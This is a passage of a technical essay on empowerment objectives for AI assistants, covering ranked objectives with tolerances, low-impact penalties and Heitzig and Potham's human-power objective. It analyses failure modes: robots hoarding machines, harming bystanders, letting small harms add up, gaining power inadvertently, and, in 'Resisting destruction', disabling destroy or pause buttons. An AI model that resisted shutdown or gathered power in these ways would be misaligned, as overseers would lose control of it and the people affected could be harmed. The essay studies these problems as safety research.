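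This significantly lowered the user's reward, though in the original layout both people still did better than with a random assistant. A sum gives equal weight to each person's bits of empowerment, so the assistant won't help the user when the bystander would lose more bits than she would gain. It also allows the assistant to harm the bystander when the user would gain more. If stepping aside were impossible in the invented case, the sum would favour pushing the box, because the user's 2.58 bits outweigh the bystander's 0.74.

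Ranking the bystander second, after the user and before any robot term, would protect him in the tied case without lowering her measured empowerment. But it would not stop the assistant from freezing him if that raised her score. Yang and colleagues did not test such a ranking. They also point out that the sum requires the assistant to have a model of what each bystander can do, and a ranking would require one too. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* addresses the separate problem of how to weigh several people's power against each other.

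### A helper with nothing to gain

The two measures of choice in Disempower-Grid came from Franzmeyer and colleagues' *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*. In that paper's grid world, the helper sometimes blocked a hallway. The agent it was helping, called the leader, could step in four directions or stay still. The helper looked 1, 3 or 12 steps ahead and estimated the leader's choices from what the leader's trained policy was likely to do, not from everything the leader could do.

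In another of their grids, the leader had to go through a door to reach an apple, and the door stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. With a long horizon and enough weight on the future, the helper stood on the switch. With a short horizon and little weight on the future, it did not settle on any coordinated behaviour, and the leader never got the apple. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the helper did not expect opening the door to increase the leader's choices. If so, its actions scored equally and its objective had no second term to decide between them, so its behaviour presumably depended on chance and any habits left from training. Although it failed to help the leader, the helper did not start gathering anything for itself.

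A self-directed term can also enter such an objective by accident. Franzmeyer and colleagues noticed that the state of their grid includes the positions of both agents, so a helper that maximized the variety of future states would partly be maximizing its own. For the leader's future position $S_L$ and the helper's future position $S_A$, the entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(S_L,S_A)=H(S_L)+H(S_A\mid S_L)$$

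If the helper cannot change the leader's part of the total, its own part determines what it does. Suppose the leader can reach 13 cells whatever the helper does, while the helper can reach 13 cells from the middle of the room and 6 from a corner. If all these cells are equally likely, the total is 7.40 bits with the helper in the middle and 6.29 bits with it in the corner. The helper would therefore leave the corner, even if the door switch was there and the door lay beyond its horizon. This is a small version of the storeroom failure, and it would happen without anyone deliberately adding a term for the robot's own empowerment.

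To prevent this, the experimenters calculated the leader's choices with the helper's actions taken as given, which removes the variety the helper creates for itself. They suspect that the substitute measure in *AvE* has the same flaw, because it contains parts of both agents' empowerment. In a comparison, a helper using that measure opened the door at horizons of two to five steps but at no other horizon up to twelve.

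In one experiment, a helper received one unit each of three resources at every step and could give each unit to either of two consumers or throw it away. Each consumer wanted only two of the three types, and the helper didn't know which. The consumers failed to get what they wanted in about 34% of their attempts when the helper handed out units at random, compared with 7% to 8% when it maximized their choices. A consumer could hold only one unit of each type, so once both had a unit of a type, giving away another or discarding it made no difference to their choices. A test of hoarding would have to give the helper a way to keep the spare unit and a reason to want it, and this experiment gave it neither.

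### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code. In its model, the programmer can accept a suggestion and type some more, reject it and type her own text instead, or finish the program. The horizon is a single human action, so the method measures how much the next thing she writes affects the future text and gives no weight to her influence after that.

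Their reasoning is that predictable text gives a programmer little influence, because anyone could have guessed what she would write. The assistant should therefore write the predictable parts and stop when a real decision comes up. To train it, Ellis and colleagues took finished programs, cut each one at a random point, and chose how much of the remaining text the assistant should learn to supply:

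$$i^*=\max\left\{i:\;-\log_2\hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid\ell_{1:n})<\eta\right\}$$

Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the program so far, split into tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model handles. The next $i$ tokens are $\ell_{n+1:n+i}$, and $\hat{\pi}$ is another language model's estimate of their probability. The threshold $\eta$ sets how unlikely the completion may be. In a study with 18 programmers, $\eta$ was 4, so the assistant learned completions with an estimated probability above one in sixteen.

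The programmers compared this assistant with an untrained model whose suggestions were capped at 20 tokens, and 78% said they would enjoy using the trained one more. They accepted 8.08% of the trained assistant's suggestions, against 6.18% of the other model's, and deleted less of the text they had accepted. The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333. The tasks were competitive programming problems, which Ellis and colleagues say can differ a lot from ordinary code.

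The method is only loosely connected to empowerment. Unpredictability sets only an upper limit on influence. For example, a joke in a code comment may be hard to guess but have no effect on the program. The finished assistant also does not calculate an empowerment score. Where its extra training gives no guidance, its behaviour comes from the original language model, so no second objective takes over. But as in the grid worlds, the method considers only one person. If predictable code contains a security flaw that harms the program's eventual users, the training does not measure their loss.

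### Whether any assistant includes a robot term

A search of published work up to October 2026 found no trained or deployed assistant whose designers deliberately included its own empowerment in the objective. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the robot's stated aim is to maximize the human's effective empowerment. Du and colleagues add human empowerment to ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020) trained a robot to reach its destination while keeping the people around it empowered, and they contrast this with self-empowerment. The game companion's objective does include its own empowerment, but the companion calculates its moves from a model of the game instead of learning them. A company could include an assistant's own empowerment in the objective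 without disclosing it, so the search is weaker evidence about commercial products than about research.

Ellis and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that someone could train an assistant to empower itself, which would create a general power-seeking agent. They say their own method does not pose this risk because it focuses on collaboration with people.

Training on self-empowerment alone has become more practical since the block-world experiments. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to learn many distinguishable skills and another to seek out states where those skills have the most varied results. They tested this method in a version of Crafter, a Minecraft-like survival game with 17 actions. Early in training, the agents learned to make and use tools, and to build houses at night, when enemies appear.

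No person was there for the agent to help or harm. The experimenters also measured empowerment over the agent's inventory, partly because an agent empowered over its own health might learn ways to make itself ill. Similarly, the storeroom robot's sensor covers only its own machines. When a designer defines an agent's options by what it possesses, some of the agent's collecting results from that definition.

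## Learning agents with ranked objectives and a tolerance

The storeroom robot calculates both of its values exactly from a model. A robot that learned them by trial and error would have only estimates, and random errors would break nearly every tie. Designers of learning agents therefore often add a tolerance, so that nearly equal values count as tied. This restores the true ties but also creates ties between actions whose true values differ.

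### Filtering actions one objective at a time

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give a general algorithm for ranked objectives. For each objective $i$, the agent learns $Q_i(s,a)$, an estimate of the total future reward it will collect on that objective if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. A discount factor $\gamma$ makes each step count for slightly less than the one before. To choose an action, the agent applies one filter per objective, in order of rank:

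$$\Delta_i=\left\{a\in\Delta_{i-1}:\;Q_i(s,a)\ge\max_{a'\in\Delta_{i-1}}Q_i(s,a')-\tau\right\}$$

$\Delta_0$ contains every available action and $\tau$ is the tolerance. The agent picks at random from the actions that pass all the filters.

Skalse and his co-authors prove that the agent ends up with the behaviour a strict ranking would choose under several conditions, one of which is that the tolerance $\tau$ is greater than zero but smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions. A designer usually can't know that difference in advance. In the storeroom that difference is zero, so no tolerance meets the condition as written. They also prove that, for any tolerance, the agent's expected loss on the first objective is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ once learning has settled.

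A designer could shrink the tolerance as the estimates improve. But Skalse and colleagues warn that if it shrinks faster than the estimates settle, the agent may wrongly discard one of two equally good actions. They recommend shrinking it very slowly so that the agent keeps both.

One of their experiments comes close to showing a second objective determining what agents do. The agents had to drive a car through a busy junction, with avoiding collisions as their first objective and reaching their destination as their second. They collided about as often as a car that acted at random, but they got better at reaching the destination. The experimenters call this failing gracefully, which is reasonable when the second objective is to finish a journey but would be less reassuring if it were to acquire machines. The cause also differs from the cause in the hall, because these agents could have avoided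 collisions but failed to learn how.

Alcaraz's (2026) doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, applies the same kind of filter to a simulated taxi that should obey rules first and earn rewards second. One example in the thesis is a choice between three actions. Action $a$ is worth 0 on the first objective and 10 on the second, $b$ is worth −1 and 20, and $c$ is worth −0.2 and 15. Negative values on the first objective stand for expected rule violations.

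| Tolerance | Actions that pass the first filter | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | $a$ | $a$ |
| From 0.2 to just below 1 | $a$, $c$ | $c$ |
| 1 or more | $a$, $b$, $c$ | $b$ |

Alcaraz uses a tolerance of 0.3, so the taxi chooses $c$. Once $c$ has passed the filter, its expected violations no longer count against it, and the taxi would choose it over $a$ even if it were worth only 10.1 on the second objective. With a tolerance of 1, the first objective has no influence.

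The thesis presents the tolerance as a way to make an agent less rigid and to protect it from estimates that haven't quite converged, such as 0.999 and 0.998 for two nearly equivalent actions. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) also keeps every action within a small margin of the best before moving to the next objective.

### A tolerance measured in bits

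In the hall, a tolerance of 0.01 bits lets the robot accept the distant crate at a ten-step horizon, because the crate reduces the person's empowerment by only 0.0065 bits. With this tolerance, the robot ignores the loss of up to about 0.7% of her options, so the number of cells she can lose depends on the horizon. At two steps she can reach 13 cells, and losing even one exceeds the tolerance because it reduces her empowerment by 0.12 bits. At ten steps she can reach 221 cells, and the robot ignores the loss of one. At twenty steps she can reach 841, and it ignores the loss of up to five. Blocking the cell right next to her would then remove three cells, or 0.005 bits, so the robot could do that too.

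A designer who lengthened the horizon from ten steps to twenty would therefore have to choose a new tolerance. *LPPG-RL* (2025) reports a similar problem with earlier ranked learning methods, whose thresholds depend on the scale of the rewards and need repeated tuning.

Alcaraz suggests another way to set the margin, as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst available actions. At 10%, a robot that can only accept or refuse the crate has a margin of 0.00065 bits, so it refuses. If it could also wall the person into a single cell, leaving her with 0 bits, the gap would be 7.79 bits and the margin 0.78 bits, so accepting and refusing would be tied again. The smaller harm of accepting the crate would then be acceptable only because the robot had a worse option, one it would never choose.

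### Small losses that add up

The robot applies the tolerance at every step, comparing each action with the best one still available. If it reduces the person's empowerment by 0.01 bits at each of 100 steps and never restores any of it, she loses 1 bit. If her options are all equally distinguishable, that halves them, for example from 128 possible outcomes to 64.

The crates show how this could happen. With a ten-step horizon and a tolerance of 0.01 bits, the robot can put an immovable crate on each of the 40 cells exactly ten steps from the person, because no single crate lowers her empowerment by more than 0.008 bits. Strict priority would have forbidden the first crate. Once all 40 are in place, she can never leave the 181 cells inside the ring, although her measured empowerment has fallen by only 0.29 bits.

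The robot could then continue inwards until it had placed 77 crates and left her 144 cells, a total loss of 0.62 bits. It would stop there because taking one more cell would remove slightly more than 0.01 bits. The loss per crate grows because each cell taken is a larger share of those that remain. If each harm instead removed the same small share of her options, the losses could continue indefinitely.

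A designer could instead measure every loss from a fixed starting point. If the total loss were limited to 0.01 bits, the robot could place one crate but not a second, because the second would bring the total to 0.013 bits. But the designer would have to update the starting point whenever the person walked somewhere else, and each update could remove earlier losses from the total.

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, distinguish the slack allowed for a single action from the slack allowed in total. They had in mind a partly self-driving car whose owner might accept a slightly slower route in exchange for less manual driving. To keep the total loss within $\delta$, they set the slack per action to

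$$\eta=(1-\gamma)\,\delta$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a total slack of 0.01 allows only 0.0001 per action. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, object that slacks this small are generally too tight to express what users want. A designer may want a tight limit on losses to a person's freedom of movement. But Wray and colleagues limit a discounted sum of rewards over time, not the person's empowerment after the next action.

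### Ties now and ties in the long run

In the hall, $V_H(a)$ is the person's empowerment right after action $a$. A learning agent usually compares actions by their long-run return. If the reward at each step is her empowerment $\mathcal{E}^H$, the return is

$$Q_H(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathcal{E}^H(s_{t+1})\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\right]$$

Two actions can tie on $V_H$ and still differ on $Q_H$. Suppose the person is in a corner, where she can reach 6 cells in two steps, so her empowerment is 2.58 bits. One machine in the storeroom can push back the walls, but the robot needs five steps to fetch and use it. She could then reach 13 cells, and her empowerment would be 3.70 bits. Her empowerment at the next step is the same whether the robot starts fetching this machine, picks up a broken fan or waits, so the three actions tie on $V_H$.

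The actions don't tie on the return. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, fetching the machine now adds about 7.3 to $Q_H$, and fetching it one step later adds about 6.6. The robot therefore fetches the useful machine at once, for the person's sake. If everything in the storeroom were as useless to her as the broken fan, the actions would tie on the return too, and the robot would collect fans as before.

The return also makes permanent losses weigh more. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and a ten-step horizon for her empowerment, losing 0.0065 bits forever lowers the return by about 0.65, far more than a tolerance of 0.01, so the robot would refuse the crate. To do so, however, it would have to learn her return in the open hall, which is about 779, to within a fraction of one unit, because a larger error could hide the loss from the crate.

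Losses can still add up, but more slowly. The same tolerance now permits a permanent loss of 0.0001 bits per action, so losing 1 bit takes 10,000 steps instead of 100. This is consistent with the limit of $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ from Skalse and colleagues, which is 1 here. The discounted total of the losses is exactly 1, because losses far in the future carry little weight.

Using the return can also create ties, as Tercan and Prabhu show with a small maze. The agent's first objective is to reach a goal square, which gives the only reward on that objective, and its second is to avoid bad squares. Without discounting, every move has the same value on the first objective because the agent could still reach the goal afterwards, so it never has to go there.

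A robot could put off helping in the same way if it compared long-run averages, which Skalse and his co-authors use when there is no discounting. The person's average empowerment would be 3.70 bits whether the robot moved her walls today or after collecting another thousand machines. Moving the walls takes the robot away from the storeroom for a few steps, so collecting first is better for its own empowerment. It faces the same choice at every later step, so it never moves the walls.

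### Waiting when actions tie

The simplest fix is to have the robot wait whenever waiting is in the tie set, which stops the collecting in the storeroom. With this rule, the robot also does not place the crate at a two-step horizon, when it cannot detect the harm, and it leaves the person's two buttons connected to the door and the doctor. The rule also prevents the losses that a tolerance would allow, because a robot that waits places no crates.

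But the rule removes most of the reasons to have a robot term. A robot with a low battery waits until it shuts down if charging doesn't change the person's measured empowerment. The unrepaired game companion would stand idle while an enemy shot a player who had five health points.

A tolerance makes this worse because the robot ignores small benefits as well as small harms. Suppose the ring of 40 crates is already there and the robot can remove them. Removing each crate would give the person less than 0.01 bits, so waiting would tie with removing the first one. The robot would never start, even though clearing the whole ring would let her out.

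Long-run returns help if they discount the future enough for delay to matter. If they are averaged instead, waiting scores the same as moving her walls, so a robot that breaks every tie by waiting never helps her.

The robot could instead ask the person before acting when the calculation produced a tie. She would know that she needed the pumps, even if the model left that out. This would protect her only if she understood what she was approving, and the robot might have to ask her many questions in a storeroom with thousands of machines.

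### Putting low impact above the robot's own options

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives asking first the highest priority. A corrigible agent is one that people can correct or shut down. Nayebi's design has five objectives, in this order:

1. Deference, which rewards proposing an action and waiting for approval.
2. Keeping the off switch usable.
3. Telling the truth.
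4. Low impact, which penalizes side effects.
5. An ordinary task reward that cannot exceed a bound $B$.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five, with weights $\alpha_1>\alpha_2>\dots>\alpha_5>0$ far enough apart to act as a ranking. For example, the low-impact weight must satisfy

$$\alpha_4>\frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

where $c_{\min}$ is a constant between −1 and 0. In effect, $|c_{\min}|$ is the smallest side effect that the proof can place above the task. The inequality works because the task reward is bounded. The hall robot's own term, $\log_2(m+1)$, is not, so no fixed weights could keep the person ahead of it however many machines it might gain. If the designer capped that term at 10 bits, the person's weight would have to be about 1,500 times the robot's to make a loss of 0.0065 bits decisive.

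Weights also cannot always reproduce a ranking. Wray and colleagues construct a four-state example in which no fixed weights produce the ranked behaviour, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a general condition under which a single reward cannot represent a person's preferences.

Nayebi's first main theorem covers a one-round game in which the assistant can act immediately, propose an action and wait for approval, or switch itself off. If the gaps between the weights are large enough, every optimal assistant proposes and waits. It also leaves the off switch as likely to work as before, sends only true messages and incurs no impact penalty. Within those limits, it does its task as well as it can. A second theorem allows for errors in the learned objectives and in planning, and shows that the probability of a violation grows at most in proportion to those errors.

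The theorem for many rounds needs a further condition. Each safety margin must be larger than

$$\varepsilon_0=\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\left(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5\right)$$

The margin for low impact is at most $\alpha_4$, while the sum in brackets is more than $4\alpha_4$, because the first three weights are all larger than the fourth. The condition can therefore hold only if $\gamma$ is below $1/9$. An agent with such a discount factor gives a loss three steps away less than 0.2% of the weight of an immediate one. Nayebi proposes larger gaps between the weights for agents that discount the future less, but by this calculation no choice of weights raises the limit above $1/9$. The guarantee thus doesn't cover a robot that discounts the future only slightly and whose small harms build up over a hundred steps.

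Nayebi's list includes neither human nor robot empowerment. To use it in the hall, a designer could borrow the fourth objective and rank it after the person's empowerment and before the robot's. The penalty is

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\mathbb{E}_{b}[u_i]-\mathbb{E}_{b'}[u_i]\right|$$

Each $u_i$ is a feature of the world that the designer wants to protect, scored from 0 to 1. $b$ is the robot's belief about the world now, and $b'$ is its prediction of the world after its action. Suppose the two features are whether the off switch works and whether the building has water. Taking a pump that supplies the building changes the second from 1 to 0, a penalty of 0.5, so the robot leaves the pump alone. Taking a broken fan changes neither, so the robot still collects every fan in the storeroom.

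This repair therefore depends on the list of features. Nayebi's proofs don't assume any particular list, so they also hold for one that leaves out the water supply. A longer list makes each feature count for less, because the penalty is an average. With 100 features, cutting off the water adds a penalty of only 0.01, which is within a tolerance of 0.01.

The designer could put the robot's own empowerment on the list. Every new machine would then count as a side effect, so the robot would stop collecting machines. But charging a flat battery would also count as a side effect, since the penalty applies to gains as well as losses.

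The penalty also compares the future with the present, regardless of who causes the change. This could help the wounded player in the game, because a companion with her health on its list would have a reason to keep her health from falling. But it could also make a household robot interfere when a person wants to use up her own food.

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein have the agent learn a penalty for side effects from feedback while it works, so nobody has to write the whole list in advance. They combine this with ranked objectives and slack, and report that the method reduced side effects in three test domains. In the hall, someone could complain about a missing pump and get it back. A complaint about the first immovable crate would come too late for that cell, though it might prevent the other 39.

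### Capping the robot's own term

In the ranking that Tercan and Prabhu study, every objective except the last has a threshold, and the agent gains nothing by exceeding it. By convention the last objective has no threshold. In the hall, that leaves the robot's own empowerment as the one term with no limit. A designer could cap it as well:

$$\tilde V_R(a)=\min\left(V_R(a),\,\kappa\right)$$

If $\kappa$ is 2 bits, the robot has a reason to collect machines until it has three. A fourth adds exactly nothing, whereas it would still add a little under a ceiling that the robot approaches but never reaches. Once the robot has three machines, acquiring and waiting are tied on both objectives, and a robot that then chose at random, as in the algorithm of Skalse and colleagues, would still acquire some more. If it waited whenever both objectives were tied, it would stop at three. It would still go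 out and charge its battery whenever a low charge could bring its empowerment below 2 bits, which the general waiting rule did not allow.

Breakdowns weaken the cap, because every spare machine then raises the expected value of the capped term. If each machine has a 10% chance of failing before the next step, that value is 1.87 bits with three machines, 1.98 with four and 1.996 with five, and it keeps rising towards 2. A tolerance of 0.01 bits on the robot's own term would stop the robot at five, provided it waited when options were tied. The tolerance restrains the robot here, whereas on the person's term it let the crates in. Alcaraz drops the tolerance for the last objective, while Skalse and his co-authors apply it to all of them.

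A cap also limits how much the robot takes but not which machines, so the robot could cut off a building's water by taking its three pumps. With a low-impact objective ranked above the capped term, the robot would take three fans instead, provided someone had put the water supply on the list.

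## An objective built on human power alone

Capping the term for the robot's own empowerment, or ranking low impact above it, works only if the designer gets the cap or the list of features right. Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed an objective without this term in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, and they revised the theory in August 2026 in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Under this objective, the robot's abilities matter only as far as they change what people can achieve, so the storeroom robot no longer has a reason to collect useless machines.

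### From goals to long-term power

Empowerment counts the outcomes a person could bring about, whether or not anyone would want them. Heitzig and Potham count goals instead. A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which the hall is warm. The robot doesn't guess which goal the person has. For each possible goal $g$, it predicts how she would act if she had that goal, and then calculates her capability, which is the discounted probability that she would reach it:

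$$C_h(s,g)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } s \text{ is in } g\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_h(s',g)\right]&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the next one, and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If the modelled world ends before she reaches the goal, her capability is 0. With $\gamma_h$ at 0.9, her capability for a goal she is sure to reach in ten steps is 0.35.

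Her individual power adds up these capabilities over all the goals:

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_g C_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, which favours reliable goals over uncertain ones. With $\zeta$ at 2 and no delay, someone who is certain to reach whichever of two goals she pursues has 1 bit of power, while someone with a 50% chance of reaching whichever of four goals she pursues has 0 bits.

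Two more formulas combine the power of different people and different times. The second is the simplest version of a more general formula:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)},\qquad L(s_t)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\right]$$

$P$ is everyone's present power and $L$ is their long-term power, which the robot tries to increase. The robot has its own discount factor, $\gamma_r$. A larger $\xi$ gives more protection to people with little power, and a larger $\eta$ gives more protection against periods of low power. The sum covers every person in the model, so it would include the bystander in Disempower-Grid.

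*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* derives most of these forms from axioms, though the constant discount in $C_h$ is just the easiest choice that satisfies them. One corollary implies that when $\xi$ is 1, no gain to one other person who also has 1 bit of power, however large, can outweigh the loss of a person's last bit, but gains to two such people can. A designer would have to raise $\xi$ to about 3.5 to ensure that gains to ten such people could not outweigh that loss.

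### What the measure picks up in the hall

Suppose each cell of the hall is a goal, $\gamma_h$ is 0.9 and $\zeta$ is 2. The person always takes the shortest route, and the floor has no walls. There are $4k$ cells exactly $k$ steps away, so her power is

$$I_h=\log_2\left(1+\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}4k\,\gamma_h^{2k}\right)=2\log_2\frac{1+\gamma_h^2}{1-\gamma_h^2}\approx 6.50\text{ bits}$$

This measure gives distant cells less weight, but it has no horizon beyond which they stop counting. The ring of 44 crates placed eleven steps away lowers her power on this measure by 0.62 bits, although it didn't change her ten-step empowerment.

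A single immovable crate ten steps away still has little effect. If it isn't in her own row or column, she loses only the cell it stands on, a loss of 0.0019 bits. Changing the discount $\gamma_h$ from 0.9 would barely increase this loss, because 0.9 is close to the value that makes it largest. A higher $\gamma_h$ gives weight to many more distant cells, so losing one matters less, while a lower $\gamma_h$ gives the blocked cell almost no weight.

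Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small grid world in 2025. A locked door stood between a simulated person and her goal, and the robot knew only that any open cell might be the goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. Each step towards the key meant that she could reach the cells behind the door sooner, a difference that a robot looking only a few steps ahead might have missed. The robot had nothing to collect in this world, so the experiment doesn't test hoarding.

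Ties from saturation should be rare under this measure. The person's capability is below 1 for any goal she hasn't yet reached, so the robot can usually raise her power a little by helping her reach it sooner. Ties from insensitivity are still possible, depending on which goals the designer includes.

The theory requires every state of the world to belong to at least one goal. Goals that describe only the person's position satisfy this, since she is always somewhere. But with those goals, taking the pumps that supply her water would not change her power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests in an appendix making every state in the world model a goal, so that nobody has to choose the set. States in which her tap works would then count, as would states in which she has fetched a broken fan from the storeroom, if she can. The tie would remain for any machine that she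 could neither use nor move and that did not affect her other goals.

Counting goals also helps with the case of the person whose two buttons the robot connected to a lamp. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with four goals, seven switches that affect none of them, and three steps in which to act. The robot can make either the goals or the switches respond to the person. The switches give her 9 bits of empowerment and the goals give her 3.70, so a robot that maximizes her empowerment chooses the switches, and she can't reach any goal. A robot that maximizes her individual power makes the goals respond, and she can reach all four. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that a robot could game the choice of goals it is scored on, and they don't claim that individual power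 is a safe objective by itself.

### Losses that almost disappear

A larger set of goals creates a new problem, because each goal makes up a smaller share of the total. If a person can reach a million goals with certainty, losing one of them lowers her power by about 1.4 millionths of a bit. Losing her water supply would lower it by more than that only if many of her goals depended on it.

Inequality between people can have a similar effect. Suppose one person has 1 bit of power and another has 20, with $\xi$ at 1. If the second person loses half of her options, $P$ falls by less than three millionths of a bit. Heitzig and Potham deliberately focus the measure on people with little power, but this gives the robot almost no reason to avoid harming a powerful person as long as anyone else in its model has little power.

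Small losses don't add up over time in $L$ either. With a discount factor of 0.99, a permanent loss of 0.0065 bits lowered the discounted sum of the person's empowerment by 0.65. But $L$ is the logarithm of a discounted sum, so if $\xi$ and $\eta$ are both 1, the same loss lowers $L$ by only 0.0065 bits.

Severe losses, unlike small ones, can still lower $L$ substantially when they are far in the future. Suppose an action would take a person from 7 bits to 0, starting 500 steps from now. With $\gamma_r$ at 0.99, this lowers $L$ by 0.88 bits. A loss of 0.0065 bits with the same delay lowers it by about 0.00004.

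### Random choice instead of a second objective

The robot doesn't always choose the action with the highest score. It chooses each action with a probability that depends on the score:

$$\pi_r(a\mid s)\propto 2^{\beta_r Q_r(s,a)}$$

$Q_r$ is the long-term human power, in bits, that the robot expects after action $a$. The parameter $\beta_r$ sets how strongly the robot prefers actions with higher $Q_r$. Heitzig and Potham keep $\beta_r$ finite because the measure may leave out an important aspect of power, and a robot that fully maximized the measure might push that aspect to an extreme.

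Actions with equal scores have equal probabilities. With three actions available in the storeroom, the robot therefore has about 1,000 machines after 3,000 steps, instead of the 3,000 it would have under strict priority. If it has a fourth action, returning a machine, it returns machines about as often as it acquires them and has about 30 on average after 3,000 steps.

But these numbers depend on how the designer lists the actions. Suppose the storeroom has 1,000 machines, and the designer lists acquiring, switching and returning each machine as separate actions. When the robot has few machines, most of its available actions are acquisitions, so choosing at random usually adds a machine. Its stock settles at around 500, where acquisitions and returns are equally common. Random choice removes the preference for having more machines, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will have few.

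The same randomness weakens the protection against small harms. With $\beta_r$ at 10 and a difference of 0.0065 bits, the odds in favour of the better action are

$$2^{10\times0.0065}\approx1.05\text{ to }1$$

This robot takes the worse action nearly half the time, although strict priority would forbid it. To make the robot favor the better action by 100 to 1, the designer would have to raise $\beta_r$ to about 1,000. An error of 0.0065 bits in the robot's estimates would then sway its choices as strongly as a real difference of that size.

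The odds are even closer to 1 to 1 if the robot gets the same choice again at every step. $Q_r$ depends on the robot's later behaviour, including its random choices. If the robot refuses an immovable crate now, it will probably accept it within a few steps, so refusing gains the person very little. With $\gamma_r$ at 0.99, the difference in score falls from 0.0065 bits to about 0.00013 bits.

The robot is less likely to take an action that causes more severe harm. With $\beta_r$ at 10, the odds against the action that leaves a person with no power after 500 steps are more than 400 to 1. Still, given enough opportunities, the robot will eventually take an unlikely action. If the odds against a harmful action are 1,024 to 1 at every step, the robot will more likely than not have taken it after about 710 steps.

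Heitzig and Potham discuss the extreme case of a switch that destroys the world. With a finite $\beta_r$, a robot that has such a switch has some chance of flipping it. They suggest calculating the scores with a small $\beta_r$ and choosing actions with a larger one. The robot would then expect to make more mistakes than it does, which would give it more reason to stay away from dangerous switches. Using two values would not help with the crate, because a robot that expects to accept the crate soon anyway gains little by refusing it.

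### Resisting destruction

Heitzig and Potham prove some of their predictions for small model worlds. In one, a robot that considers only a person's present power asks her to confirm a command once before it obeys, if she makes mistakes 10% of the time and her $\gamma_h$ is 0.99. Another is about the robot's own survival. The robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button, and it assumes that the person will press each enabled button with a fixed probability per step. She can achieve more while the robot is active, but a working button also adds to her power, because pausing or destroying the robot may be one of her goals.

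For most settings, the robot disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button enabled unless it expects to be paused too often or considers its help too valuable. The proof covers a robot that always takes the best action. The table applies the formulas in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* to a person who can reach 100 goals with the robot's help. The chance of a pause is 1% per step, $\gamma_r$ is 0.99, and $\xi$ and $\eta$ are 1.

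| Goals she can reach without the robot | If the chance of destruction is 1% per step | If it is 0.1% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Disables both buttons | Disables both buttons |
| 70 | Enables only the pause button | Enables only the pause button |
| 95 | Enables only the pause button | Enables both buttons |

With a 1% chance of destruction, the robot disables even the pause button if she could reach fewer than about 49 goals without it. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham put this threshold at about 1, but they have since changed the condition for the destroy button. Under the newer formulas, a robot that slightly more than doubles what a person can achieve will not let her pause it.

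The robot resists being destroyed because people would lose its help, and its own survival has no value in the formula. This is the self-preservation that Salge and Polani hoped would emerge from a long-horizon human term. It becomes a problem when the person wants to destroy the robot for a good reason. The proof treats her pressing the button as a random event, so the robot learns nothing from it. If its model leaves out the water supply, the robot will not count the harm of taking the pumps and will overestimate how much she would lose by destroying it.

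### Power gained while helping

Heitzig and Potham also expect the robot to gain power for itself while it helps people, possibly more than the people gain. They call this inadvertent power-seeking and offer it in the 2026 paper as one of several hypotheses, without formal analysis. Their example is a robot that does research and shares its findings, some of which only the robot can understand.

The supplement to the 2025 paper by Heitzig and Potham describes a simple case in which a robot opens a series of boxes full of switches, each of which controls some part of the world. Fewer than half the switches in each box have labels that the person can read. The robot gives her those and keeps the rest, because handing over switches she can't use would delay opening the next box. If each box has two readable switches and three unreadable ones, then after 100 boxes she has 200 switches and the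 robot has 300.

The robot doesn't use its 300 switches, since that would also take time. But if each new box became available only after the robot had flipped the leftover switches from the last one, it would flip them without knowing what the person wanted those parts of the world to be like.

This differs from the storeroom failure because the robot opens boxes only as long as doing so helps the person. Dropping the robot term therefore stops the robot from systematically collecting machines that are no use to anyone, but it doesn't stop it from collecting useful ones. A capable robot may find that many machines and a lot of money are useful for helping people.

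Heitzig and Potham say it is debatable whether this is a problem if people's power rises as well. That seems reasonable as long as the robot's objective and its model of the world are right. If either is wrong, or if someone else takes control of the robot, the 300 switches become dangerous.

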